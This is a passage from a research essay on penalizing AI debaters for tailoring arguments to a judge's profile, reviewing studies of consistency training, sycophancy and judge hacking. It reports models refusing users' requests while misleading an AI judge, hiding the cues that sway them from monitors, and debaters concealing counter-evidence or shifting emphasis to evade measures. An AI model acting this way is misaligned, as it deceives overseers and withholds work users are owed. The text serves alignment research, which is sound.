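Suppose a debater argues that a city should charge drivers to enter its center at rush hour. The judge may be a transport economist or the owner of a shop in the center. The argument for the economist says that traffic jams are an externality, gives the example of a freight truck stuck behind commuters, and reports that a charge in a nearby city sped up buses and deliveries, although some shops lost customers. The debater could change this for the shop owner in five ways:

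- define "externality" as a cost that people impose on others without paying for it
- replace the freight truck with a late bread delivery
- mention deliveries before buses
- leave out the lost customers
- change the justification, from making drivers pay for the delays they cause to bringing more shoppers into the center

The definition, the new example and the new order could all help the shop owner follow the argument. Leaving out the lost customers hides the fact that matters most to him. The new justification is harder to classify, because both justifications could be true.

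| Change for the shop owner | What a next-token penalty charges for | What a claim-level penalty charges for |
|---|---|---|
| Defining "externality" | The start of the definition | Nothing |
| Using a bread delivery as the example | The words that differ | Nothing, unless the example is also evidence |
| Mentioning deliveries first | The point where the two orders part | Nothing |
| Leaving out the lost customers | The point where they would have come up | The omission, if the checker looks for it |
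| Changing the justification | The start of the new justification | The new justification |

A next-token penalty such as Response Matching falls almost entirely where a definition starts, because the model will probably finish the definition in much the same way for either judge. The same is true of an omission. If the debater always defines the term for the shop owner and never for the economist, the penalty at that point is one bit. It is also one bit if the debater always leaves out the lost customers for the shop owner and never for the economist. The penalty therefore treats explaining and concealing alike.

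A penalty on the divergence between whole arguments has a different flaw. Including a definition for only one judge already raises the divergence to its one-bit maximum, so a debater that accepts the penalty for the definition can also leave out the lost customers without increasing the penalty.

A claim-level penalty can avoid both problems, but its checker has to list facts that count against the debater's side as well as facts in its favor. Otherwise, the debater will not be penalized for omissions.

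### What the definition costs

Suppose the debater defines "externality" in 70% of its arguments for shop owners and never for economists. Including the definition raises its win rate with a shop owner by 0.07, or about 0.05 averaged over all its arguments for shop owners. The divergence between the two sets of arguments is about 0.5 bits. A penalty weight of 0.144, roughly the lowest that stopped the tailoring in the earlier two-judge example, makes the penalty 0.072. If half of the judges are shop owners, the debater's average win rate rises by only 0.025, so it does better without the definition.

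The debater could avoid the penalty by defining the term for everyone, but with a limit of 150 words, the definition would displace something else. If that lowers the win rate with economists by 0.12, the average falls by 0.025, and the debater again does better without the definition. With these numbers, defining the term only some of the time also scores lower than never defining it, whatever the frequency. The debater therefore drops the definition, and the shop owner has to guess what the word means. If the definition lowered the win rate with economists by only 0.04, the debater would include it for everyone.

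A claim-level penalty doesn't apply to definitions, so the debater includes one for a shop owner and leaves it out for an economist. How much this matters depends on how much tailoring explanations to people improves their understanding.

### Do fitted explanations help people understand?

In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training each read three plain-language summaries of medical studies written by experts. Each person then asked a chatbot questions about three other studies, and an AI used those questions to write them a personal summary of each study. People understood the personal summaries better, scoring 9.83 on average compared with 9.03 (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.21 to 1.39). But 13 of the 50 did worse with the personal summaries, mostly by one point. The two kinds of summary also differed in length and style, and everyone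 read the personal ones last, so tailoring may not explain the whole gain.

Education, health literacy and familiarity with the topic didn't predict who gained. A debater might therefore learn little about what to explain from a judge profile that lists such facts, and more from the judge's questions. Readers' ratings of a summary were also unrelated to how well they understood it, so a debater that learns from a judge's approval could end up giving explanations that feel clear but don't improve understanding.

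Chan and colleagues also tested how accurate AI summaries remain when the model can read a profile of the reader. Medical literature supported 67% of the explanations that GPT-4o added to the source when it had no profile, and 52% when it had a profile written as a list of facts about the reader. The claims that GPT-4o took from the source stayed almost as accurate (95% without the profile, 94% with it). An AI judge did this scoring against a few short extracts, so some explanations may have failed only because the extracts didn't cover them. Still, all five models showed a similar drop, which suggests that explanations tailored to the reader need checking even when the underlying argument doesn't.

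The order of an explanation may matter a good deal to how well people understand it. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) tested explanations of why a system recommended something. Participants answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order was based on their own history, compared with 64% to 73% for three other ways of ordering the same kind of explanation. A next-token penalty would discourage a debater from reordering its explanation for each judge in this way. However, a debater free to reorder could also put its opponent's best point last, and the study did not test a setting with an opponent.

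Fitting an explanation to a stated level of expertise has worked less well. *ELI-Why* (2025) found that explanations GPT-4 wrote for different levels of education often missed the intended level and served advanced learners worst. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), brief explanations by experts helped learners who did well at the start, while longer AI-written ones were no better than learning alone. AI judges nevertheless rated the longer explanations higher. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), novice programmers found short AI-written error messages less taxing to read than standard ones, but they did not fix errors significantly faster. Novices made only five to seven successful fixes with each type of message, too few to settle whether the AI-written messages speed up fixes.

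Good adaptation can also go beyond defining a word. In *ExPerT* (2026), a system explaining how computers schedule tasks restructures the whole explanation for novices, compares the trade-offs between scheduling policies for proficient users, and uses formal theory for experts. These versions make different claims, so a claim-level penalty would discourage them too.

There is some evidence that leaving out counter-evidence harms lay judges most. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who couldn't solve a problem themselves benefited most from explanations, and that listing an answer's merits and demerits made lay users less likely to accept a wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent can supply the demerits, but may not have room for all of them in 150 words.

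### Judges who disagree before the debate starts

None of these studies included an opponent. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate with judges who held opposing beliefs. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. They assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. They gave an initial verdict, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant for three rounds, and then gave a final verdict.

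| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before consultancy | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The debaters knew only what the judges' questions revealed about their beliefs, yet accuracy rose by about seven points in both groups. Debate can therefore help judges with opposing beliefs even when the debaters have no profile of them. The comparison with consultancy is less secure because the researchers chose the debate judges from people who had already taken part in consultancy, and favored those who had engaged most thoughtfully.

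In a second experiment, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges personas made from the human judges' demographic details and answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. These judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. That gap is small, though Rahman and colleagues highlight it. If each figure comes from 448 debates, as many as there were human sessions, chance alone would often produce a gap of two points. A GPT-4o judge without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, so giving the judge a persona made far more difference than telling the debaters about it.

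In this experiment, tailoring had little effect on the AI judges' accuracy. That gives a trainer little reason to protect tailoring to a judge's beliefs, but the test was weak. The debaters were untrained and might exploit a persona more effectively after training. The AI judges also agreed with the people they imitated in only 66% of debates, and chance agreement would be 50%.

The evidence for tailoring is somewhat stronger when judges differ in what they know or ask than when they differ in what they believe. A trainer could therefore penalize differences between arguments for a conservative and a liberal, but allow some differences between arguments for a novice and an expert. But real profiles mix the two kinds of difference. "Shop owner", for example, suggests both a lack of training in economics and a financial interest in the answer.

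### When different treatment is correct

Research on bias in AI has faced a similar problem. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 tests of bias in language models and found that 32 favored models that ignore differences between groups. Those differences sometimes matter, as with the US military draft, which applies to men but not women. Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of questions, each with 1,000 where the groups call for different answers and 1,000 where they don't.

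They used two measures. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for different treatment that a model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is

correct answers that treat groups differently / (those answers + answers that treat groups differently when they shouldn't)

They then tried four standard prompts that tell a model to be unbiased. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case, even on questions of fact. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation denied it after one of these prompts. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. These results came from prompting, not training, so they only suggest what a penalty would do.

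The same two measures could show whether an invariance penalty also suppresses useful adaptation. Suppose a trainer has 100 pairs of judge profiles that call for different explanations and 100 that don't. Before the penalty, the debater adapts correctly in 80 of the first group and adapts needlessly in 40 of the second. Its difference awareness is 0.80 and its contextual awareness is 80/120 = 0.67. After the penalty, the counts fall to 30 and 5. Contextual awareness rises to 30/35 = 0.86 but difference awareness drops to 0.30, so a trainer who reported only contextual awareness would overlook the loss of useful adaptation and conclude that the penalty had worked.

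*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models with such results can recognize relevant differences but default to equal treatment when they must identify a difference and decide what follows from it in one step. Splitting the task into two steps improved results across four benchmarks and ten models. A trainer could similarly decide whether a profile calls for a different explanation before the debater writes anything. The debater shouldn't make that decision itself, because a reward for winning would teach it to call every difference relevant.

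### Labeling pairs before training

Demir and colleagues used labels of this kind, and their main experiment penalized differences that race or gender didn't justify. They labeled 1,737 pairs of prompts invariant, meaning both people should get the same answer. Another 379 were dependent, because a good answer has to take race or gender into account, as when someone asks for notable female or male filmmakers. The remaining 466 were agnostic, because either the same answer or different answers would be reasonable, as with advice before a blind date.

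In a separate experiment, the training data mixed invariant pairs, dependent pairs, and prompts that mentioned no group. The penalty applied only to the invariant pairs, and the rest earned the ordinary reward. AI judges scored how well the models adapted their answers to dependent pairs. With the ordinary reward alone, this score fell during training, mainly because the model's judgment and tone got worse. With either of two invariance objectives, Reward Symmetrization or Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, the score stayed close to its starting level. Models trained with these objectives still used information about race or gender as much as the model trained without a penalty. On agnostic pairs, which were not part of the training, models with a penalty scored better on both consistency and adaptation.

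Results on multiple-choice tests were less favorable. On questions that call for different treatment, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching scored below ordinary training, so the model may have lost some ability to notice relevant differences. In loan-style decisions, the gap between groups ended at the same level with or without a penalty. The three AI judges agreed only moderately on how well the models adapted, giving identical scores 72% of the time. Selective penalties look promising on this evidence, but they did not fully separate permitted changes from penalized ones.

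Debate training needs a label for each part of the argument, because labels for whole pairs are too coarse. Demir and colleagues call a pair invariant if both answers should have the same advice, depth, tone and assumed ability. An economist and a shop owner need different depth, so their pair would have to be labelled dependent. Dependent pairs carry no penalty, so the debater would be free to hide the lost customers as well as to define "externality".

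### A fixed argument with a free explanation

One way to label parts is to split the debater's text in two. The first part states the main claims, the evidence for them and the strongest evidence against them, and has to be the same for every judge. The second part explains the first and can vary by judge. The penalty applies only to the first part. In the congestion charge example, the debater has to tell the shop owner about the lost customers in the first part, and can define "externality" and describe the bread delivery in the second.

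Each part needs its own word limit, or a definition will still take space from evidence. The second part also needs a rule against new claims, which another model could enforce by comparing it with the first. Chan and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when models added explanations for a particular reader, which suggests the checker would often find violations. This rule would also block the kind of explanation *ExPerT* describes, where an expert needs a different account and not only different words.

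The judge's vote might be the wrong reward for the explanation. The trainer could instead ask the judge factual questions about both sides' arguments and reward the explanation when she answers correctly. If she can define an externality and say who lost customers, she has understood the debate, whichever side she votes for. Nobody seems to have tried this with debaters.

A simpler version gives every judge the same text with optional notes, and lets each judge open the ones she needs. Because the notes are identical, the debater can't tailor them to a particular judge. Experts don't have to read the definitions, so the debater loses few or no votes by including them. This works well for vocabulary, but poorly for a judge who doesn't realize she has misunderstood something.

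### Canceling permitted changes before comparing arguments

Another approach lets the debater write freely and removes permitted differences before measuring those that remain. Demir and colleagues' word-swapping rules did this for race and gender. The rules did not change quotations or fixed phrases such as "Black Friday", and applying them twice restored the original text.

Suppose the debater defines "externality" for the shop owner but uses that space for another point when addressing the economist, and the arguments are otherwise identical. The shop owner votes for the version with the definition 60% of the time and for the version without it 53% of the time. The economist votes for them 48% and 60% of the time, respectively, because she cares about the point that the definition replaces. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching would find gaps of 0.07 and 0.12 and penalize the debater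 for a harmless difference. Both gaps disappear if a rule adds the definition to the economist's version before the shop owner reads it, and replaces the definition with the missing point in the shop owner's version before the economist reads it.

A trainer could write such rules for definitions by agreeing on a glossary in advance, so that a program can insert or delete each entry. A program could also sort the evidence into a standard order before comparing arguments. Swapping examples is harder, because someone has to decide that a late bread delivery and a delayed freight truck make the same point equally well. None of these rules would put back the missing fact about lost customers, so the comparison would still detect that omission if it affected votes.

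Broader rules cancel more differences, including harmful ones. If a language model rewrote each argument to suit the other judge, it might remove flattery and selective emphasis along with the definitions. The measured gap would then be small even though the two judges had heard quite different cases.

### Who decides which changes are useful?

Debaters can use any freedom a trainer leaves them in explaining a term to slant the explanation. "A fee for the delay you cause other people" and "a tax on driving to work" both explain what a congestion charge is, but each favors one side. A reward for winning would push debaters toward slanted explanations. An agreed glossary prevents this only for the terms its writers thought to include, and the writers can be biased too.

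The new justification for the shop owner is the hardest case. A defender of tailoring could say that the charge has several benefits, and that it makes sense to give each person the reasons that matter to her. That is persuasive when the question is what a particular person should do, as in the vacation example, where the answer depended on whether someone had a passport. It is less persuasive when the judge has to decide what the whole city should do. If an economist and a shop owner vote for the charge for unrelated reasons, they haven't confirmed each other's verdict, and neither has tested the reasons the other relied on.

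Wang and colleagues separate descriptive questions, which have factual answers, from normative ones, which depend on values. The accuracy of a definition of "externality" is mostly a descriptive question. Whether a shop owner should hear about shops before buses is normative, and the people who write the rules may not share the judges' values. Wang and colleagues advise against averaging scores across their eight sets of questions because each set reflects different value judgments. A single invariance score for a debater would likewise hide the choices made by the score's designers.

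Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels rest on "contestable normative claims" and decided to publish their prompt pairs without their scoring criteria. By default, they labeled positively framed requests invariant, and they allowed the dependent label only when the labeler could name the specific content that should differ. A debate trainer could similarly permit a change only when someone can say what it explains. Under that rule, a debater could clearly define "externality" for one judge but could not leave out the lost customers.

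This default favors consistency, so the burden falls on judges whose needs are hard to describe in advance. A trainer could reduce that problem by showing economists and shop owners both versions of the same argument and asking each group whether it objects to what the other heard. If the shop owners object only to the missing customers and the economists object to nothing, the trainer has a reason beyond the designer's judgment to permit the definition and penalize the omission. Where the groups disagree, as they might over the new justification, the trainer still has to decide whether to penalize the change.

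## Can a debater keep adapting to the judge despite the penalty?

A debater can probably keep adapting to its judge, though less openly. An invariance penalty reduces the differences the trainer measures, on the kinds of prompts the trainer includes. The reward for winning still encourages the debater to adapt in every other way. The evidence again comes from outside debate, from models that answer questions or write responses for an AI judge.

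### Differences the measure leaves out

Two arguments can make the same claims but put them in a different order, give them different amounts of space, or differ in how warm or confident they sound. A penalty that compares only the claims doesn't apply to these differences.

Suppose a debater always says that a nuclear plant would be cheap to run, cut emissions and take ten years to build. It uses 100 of its 150 words on running costs when the judge is an economist, and 100 on emissions when the judge is a conservationist. A checker that lists claims would find no difference between the two texts. But a comparison of the whole texts would find the maximum divergence of one bit, because anyone could tell from either text which judge it was meant for.

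In the earlier example with judges L and R, the neutral argument wins 0.60 of the time and full tailoring wins 0.70. Suppose the debater can also shift the emphasis of the neutral argument, so that it wins 0.65 with the judge it suits and 0.45 with the other. At λ = 0.15, a penalty on whole texts leads the debater to write the neutral argument for both judges. A penalty on claims leads it to shift the emphasis for each judge, because changes in emphasis aren't penalized. The debater then wins 0.65 of the time and keeps half the gain from tailoring, however high λ is.

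The trainer could detect this by showing each version to both judges, since each version would win 20 percentage points more often with the judge it suits. A penalty on that gap would cover differences in emphasis but not differences that don't affect votes. Adding more features to the measure risks penalizing useful explanation, so most measures will have gaps, some of them deliberate.

A penalty that made a debater give every judge the same multiple-choice answers would not reliably keep its written arguments the same. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked models the same kinds of political question in multiple-choice form and in free text, and scored the political stance of each answer. For the seven open-weight models in their main analysis, the two scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of cases.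 Some of the disagreement is scoring error, because the AI judges that rated the free text often disagreed with one another.

### When a stricter measure hides the influence

A designer could try to close these gaps by training the debater to match its wording exactly across judges. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) comes close to this. Imran and colleagues suspected that BCT also trains the model not to mention the cue, since the model learns to copy a response to a prompt without the cue, and that response never mentions it. The model could then keep following the cue without showing this in its reasoning.

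To test this, they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on multiple-choice questions that came with someone else's argument for a wrong answer. They compared BCT with rate matching applied only to how often the model chose the cued answer. They then tested the models on much harder questions from the expert-level benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, using the trained cue and five new ones, including a user's guess and a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation. They counted how often a cue switched the model to the cued answer and, when it did, how often the response mentioned the cue.

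| Result after training | BCT | Rate matching |
|---|---|---|
| Following the trained cue | Fell in both models, by more than with rate matching | Fell in both models |
| Following new cues, on average | Fell in Llama, no significant change in gpt-oss | Fell in both models |
| Mentioning the trained cue when swayed by it | Fell substantially in both models | Fell in gpt-oss only |
| Mentioning new cues when swayed by them, on average | Fell substantially in both models | No significant fall, and a rise in gpt-oss |
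| Training examples or sampled responses | 4,096 | 16,384 |

BCT failed on new cues in gpt-oss mainly because the model became more likely to stick with the planted earlier answer. Models trained with BCT on clean prompts only still mentioned cues about as often as before, so the drop in mentions came from training on prompts with the cue rather than from fine-tuning alone.

Rate matching kept most of the mentions but used about four times as much compute as BCT. It needed only 64 questions, but it sampled 128 responses to each of two prompts per question. BCT used 2,048 questions with cues and 2,048 ordinary instructions.

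Imran and colleagues point out several limits. They counted even oblique references to the cue as mentions if the text would make no sense without it, so a monitor who didn't know what to look for would probably catch fewer. They sampled one response per prompt, so some of the switches happened by chance. Both models were small by current standards, and the tasks were all multiple-choice. Rewarding only outcomes also doesn't guarantee open reasoning. If nearly every response that follows a cue also mentions it, a penalty for following the cue will discourage the mention too. That might explain why gpt-oss mentioned the trained cue less often even after rate matching.

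A trainer who reads a debater's private reasoning might find direct evidence of tailoring, such as "the judge is an economist, so lead with cost". A penalty that compared the private reasoning word for word across judges would discourage the debater from writing that sentence, perhaps before it discouraged leading with cost. Penalizing only the visible argument avoids direct pressure on the reasoning, and penalizing changes in the argument's claims rather than its wording reduces the indirect pressure.

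### Judges the debater infers

A debater may also infer which judge it has from details that are the same in both copies of a counterfactual pair, such as the task format or the wording of the question. Its arguments then don't differ between the copies, because it has drawn the same conclusion about the judge each time.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested how much models' answers depend on who appears to be asking. Standard audits of political bias give a model a questionnaire and usually find that it leans left. The researchers gave six models three such questionnaires, changing only how the asker introduced himself, and collected 30,990 responses. For survey questions, they compared each answer with those of Democrats and Republicans in opinion polls. On 30 of the most partisan questions, they also asked the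 models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Introduction | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across six models) | Models say the asker wants the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% | 87% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% | 19% |

When the asker gave no introduction, the models expected nearly the same answer to please them as they did for a progressive asker. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to describe the anonymous asker. Of 353 responses, 94% named a researcher, pollster or academic, often citing the multiple-choice format. Few trainers would think to vary the format in their counterfactual pairs.

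A debate trainer might treat the prompt with no judge profile as neutral and train the debater to argue the same way for every judge as it does for that prompt. If the debater assumes that a judge with no profile is an academic, it would learn to give every judge arguments suited to academics, and it would not be penalized because its arguments would not vary by judge.

The study shows clearly that a stated identity changes the answers, but its claim about unnamed askers is less certain. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of what the asker wants may not explain its answer. They also report that models leaning further left by default moved further right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80 across six models), and they interpret this as a sign of adapting to an audience. But a model that starts further left must move further to reach a conservative answer,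 so the same correlation would appear if every model treated "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to sound like one.

The question's wording can also reveal the judge's politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions about the same policy in the vocabulary of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They tested ten models on ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Every model's answers moved toward the side whose vocabulary the question used, by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Changing the vocabulary reversed which side the open-weight models supported in 16.9% of pairs. The three closed models reversed in 4.2% of pairs, mostly because of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which reversed in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs.

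Questions that contained a political assumption had a larger effect, 1.14 points on average. In one example, the immigration question mentioned either pressure on public services or contributions to economic growth. Part of that effect may be reasonable, because a different premise can justify a different answer. Swapping loaded terms also changes a question's meaning somewhat. But a judge who asks about "illegal immigrants" still reveals something about her politics to a debater, even if her profile identifies her only as a nurse.

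The penalty can also miss adaptation if the paired profiles vary the wrong traits. In the same study, the models' answers depended heavily on whether a user's biography said liberal or conservative, and hardly at all on race, gender, age or education. A trainer who varied only age and education might find little to penalize and conclude that the debater doesn't tailor its arguments. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested 13 models and found that some respond more to a user's identity label and others to a stated opinion, so pairs that vary only one may miss adaptation to the other.

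Language models can find such signals in ordinary conversation. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026), two models detected people's politics from their posts on Reddit and Debate.org, even when they discussed general subjects. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) uses the term "implicit personalization" for a model changing its response to fit the background it has inferred.

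A trainer could check whether a debater is inferring the judge's traits by leaving the profile blank and varying only an incidental signal, such as one loaded word in the judge's question. Making the debater commit to its arguments before the judge is drawn prevents it from adapting to the individual judge, but not to the pool as a whole.

### Consistency that depends on the prompt

A debater could also learn to ignore the judge profile only when it appears in the same position as in training. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They used two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of consistency training: BCT, rate matching, activation consistency training (ACT), and attention consistency training, which matches how the model distributes its attention over the question. The training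 cue was a suggested answer, such as "I believe the answer is B", and always came before the question.

When test questions had the cue in that place, every method removed at least 80% of its harmful effect, meaning the cases where a wrong suggestion made a model abandon a right answer. When the cue came after the answer options, ACT and attention training removed only 14% to 28%. In a separate test with the cue at the very end of the prompt, Llama was more easily swayed after BCT than before.

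Rate matching on Llama depended least on position, and its reduction was only 23 percentage points smaller just after the options than at the front. On Gemma, the trained model answered D to 54% of questions that had no cue, which made rate matching seem to hold up well there too. A model that usually answers D appears to resist any suggestion of A, B or C, whether or not it has learned to ignore suggestions. A debater with one favorite argument could look consistent in the same way.

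When Gupta and colleagues placed BCT's training cue at four different positions, the effect extended to cues at the end of the prompt in both models, but on Llama this change halved the reduction for cues at the front. Cue position would probably matter in debate, because a judge's profile usually comes at the top of the prompt, while a judge who asks questions reveals her views partway through the transcript.

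The training also weakened correct suggestions, which lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as wrong ones. The ratio was higher for BCT on Llama, but only because BCT barely reduced the influence of wrong suggestions there. When BCT's training answers took into account whether the suggestion was right, the model kept more of its response to correct suggestions but resisted wrong ones less. This adds to the evidence that a debater could lose useful changes in explanation along with harmful tailoring.

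Earlier work had identified a few attention heads (components that move information between parts of the prompt) that carry a cue to the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset these heads to the values they would have had without the cue, which corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that cues still caused after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The training seems to have reduced the cues' influence without removing the mechanism behind it, and a cue in a new place could still affect the answer through that mechanism.

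The models were small and answered with a single letter, whereas BCT and rate matching were designed for models that reason in writing first. Only 14 of the 27 predictions the researchers recorded in advance were correct, though some of the others missed narrowly. The exact percentages may not transfer to a debater, but the change with position appeared in both models. This suggests that a trainer could keep some kinds of profile, some positions and some rounds out of training and measure tailoring there.

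### One text that suits every judge

If a debater gives every judge the same text, the penalty is zero whatever the text says. The debater may have written the text for the majority of the pool, as it could under commitment, or combined points for each group in one argument. An argument for the nuclear plant that devotes half its words to cost and half to emissions could win 0.63 of the time with both judges, more often than the neutral argument. This is often good arguing, and it isn't tailoring in the sense used so far because the text doesn't change with the judge's profile.

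Using the same wording for every judge becomes a problem when each group understands it differently. Suppose the debater writes that the plant "protects what this town depends on". The economist takes this to mean low bills and the conservationist takes it to mean clean air, so each votes for a promise the debater hasn't made. Comparing texts can't detect this, because only the readers' interpretations differ. A trainer could instead ask judges from each group to restate the debater's claim in their own words, then compare their answers.

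A debater could also exploit a weakness that all its judges share. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from an AI judge's scores on tasks without checkable answers. They trained a small judge to imitate the reasoning and scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the small judge's scores and used the large model to check the results. Both judges' scores rose, so the training appeared to have worked.

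The researchers then read 100 of the responses and found the same deception throughout. The model declined to do what the user had asked and added text that misled the judge about whether declining was the right response. The large judge was still misled after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this deception.

The responses also misled OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. On a public benchmark, it preferred them to a baseline model's responses about 90% of the time in creative writing, which put the trained Llama above far stronger models, including Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder prompts, the trained Llama won only 39% of comparisons. Another version of Llama, trained with a judge that compares two responses as a debate judge does, won 91% in creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts.

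An invariance penalty would not have helped, because the model used the same approach with every judge. But exploits don't always transfer between judges. When Liu and colleagues trained models against judges that gave a score without reasoning first, a large judge's scores eventually fell while the training judge's kept rising. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that exploits learned against two judges partly fooled a judge from another model family, but exploits learned against a third hardly fooled it.

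The penalty could make it more attractive to exploit weaknesses that the judges share. Suppose one misleading argument wins with probability 0.65 before both L and R. Without a penalty, the debater prefers tailoring, which wins with probability 0.70. At λ = 0.15, it switches to the misleading argument, which incurs no penalty and beats the neutral argument's 0.60. No experiment has shown this happening. Unlike Liu's setup, a debate also includes an opponent who can tell the judge about the deception, and in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, an opponent helped keep verdicts accurate.

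Different AI judges can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that an argument is honest. A better check is whether their verdicts are right on questions with known answers. Questions of value have no answer key, so the best available check may be human readers with time to verify the claims.

### Whether weaker adaptation is good enough

The penalty could still be useful even if debaters keep adapting to the judge. A debater that can no longer openly flatter its judge, and has to rely on emphasis or guesswork, may gain much less from knowing the judge. For example, a penalty that cut the gain from tailoring from ten percentage points to three would be worth having.

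Some evidence supports this reply. In the audit study, vague hints about the asker changed the answers much less than a declared political identity did. On the 30 most partisan questions, answers moved less than a tenth as far for a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American" as for a conservative Republican. Saying that the asker worked at a left- or right-wing think tank also had a smaller effect than stating a political identity. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, consistency training usually reduced the influence of new kinds of cue, though not as much as it reduced the influence of the cue used in training. In the large persuasion experiments described earlier, personalization added little to an AI's influence on people.

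Other results count against it. Subtle signals aren't always weak. In the open-weight models that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested, changing the vocabulary moved answers by 0.88 points on average, while the gap between liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.83 to 1.48. The comparison is rough because the vocabulary, unlike the user's politics, was part of the question. Training also sometimes strengthened influences it hadn't targeted. For example, BCT increased the influence of the planted earlier answer in gpt-oss and of cues at the end of the prompt in Llama.

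Debate training also rewards debaters for suiting the judge, which these experiments did not. An advantage that survives the penalty could therefore grow, as a small one did in Demir and colleagues' experiment even under the best penalty.

Further training can also weaken the effect. Gupta and colleagues gave their models 125 more steps of training on harmless instructions, and every model became easier to sway. The Gemma models lost 19% to 45% of what consistency training had gained. Most of this was probably a general effect of the extra training, because the original model also became easier to sway. A trainer would still need to retest a debater after any later change to the model.

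Tailoring that has a smaller effect on win rates can also be harder to correct. When a debater only changes which points it emphasizes for each judge, the opponent has no false claim to refute. If the penalty stops the debater from flattering judges but not from changing its emphasis, tailoring wins it fewer votes, but the judge is less likely to notice the tailoring that remains.

The reply therefore holds if the debater's total advantage from knowing the judge falls, including the part the penalty doesn't measure. A falling penalty score doesn't show this, because the debater can lower its score by moving its tailoring to features outside the measure. Raising λ won't reduce that tailoring and may lead the debater to leave out useful explanation. The trainer would do better to add those features to the measure, or to draw the judge after the arguments are fixed.

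## How could a penalty be tested in a real debate setup?

Researchers could train several debaters that differ only in how training treats the judge profile, then compare how often different kinds of judges reach the right answer. Published work already provides the training methods and the statistics. The harder parts are finding questions with known answers where tailoring arguments to the judge helps debaters, and running enough debates to detect a small effect.

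### Choosing the debates

A good test bed has debaters that improve with training, judges who know less than the debaters, questions with known answers, and judges whose profiles affect their votes. No published setup has all four. The DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues has the first three but not the fourth, because a judge's politics should not affect her view of a mathematics problem. Their data and training algorithm are also proprietary.

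Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) published the code for *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 8B to debate multiple-choice questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches for the same side, played the debate out from both, and learned to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in its side. The fully trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the model before this stage of training. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Learning from pairs of speeches is simpler than full reinforcement learning. A trainer could subtract a penalty from each speech's score, but would need to sample more than two speeches to estimate how often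 a debater makes a particular claim.

Short stories have the same weakness as mathematics, because few judges care in advance why a fictional family is traveling. Contested facts would work better. Rahman and colleagues used COVID-19 claims and 184 climate claims. About four in five of the climate claims were true, so a judge who called them all true would score about 80%. An experimenter should therefore balance the set or measure how well verdicts correlate with the truth, as Kenton and colleagues did. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* offers a useful design. It covers ten unfamiliar topics, such as supersonic aircraft, each with one true and one false general belief and ten pairs of specific claims that fit those beliefs. An experimenter can sort judges by general belief and have the debaters argue over a specific claim. One hundred pairs are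 too few, and no outside experts checked them, so the experimenter would have to write many more and have them checked.

The judge must also have something to learn from the debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) hypothesizes that debate helps when the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone. If the judge already knows the answers, every version of the training will look equally good.

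A cheap pilot could show whether tailoring pays before anyone trains a model. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by sampling many arguments and keeping those that scored best with the judge. Choosing the best of ten was enough to expose judge hacking in some settings. The full version, with critiques and rebuttals, took 52,500 model calls and about $500 per question, but a tailoring pilot needs only opening arguments:

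1. The debater writes 50 openings for judge L and 50 for judge R.
2. Both judges score all 100.
3. The experimenter compares the average win rate from using each judge's best opening with that of the best single opening for both.

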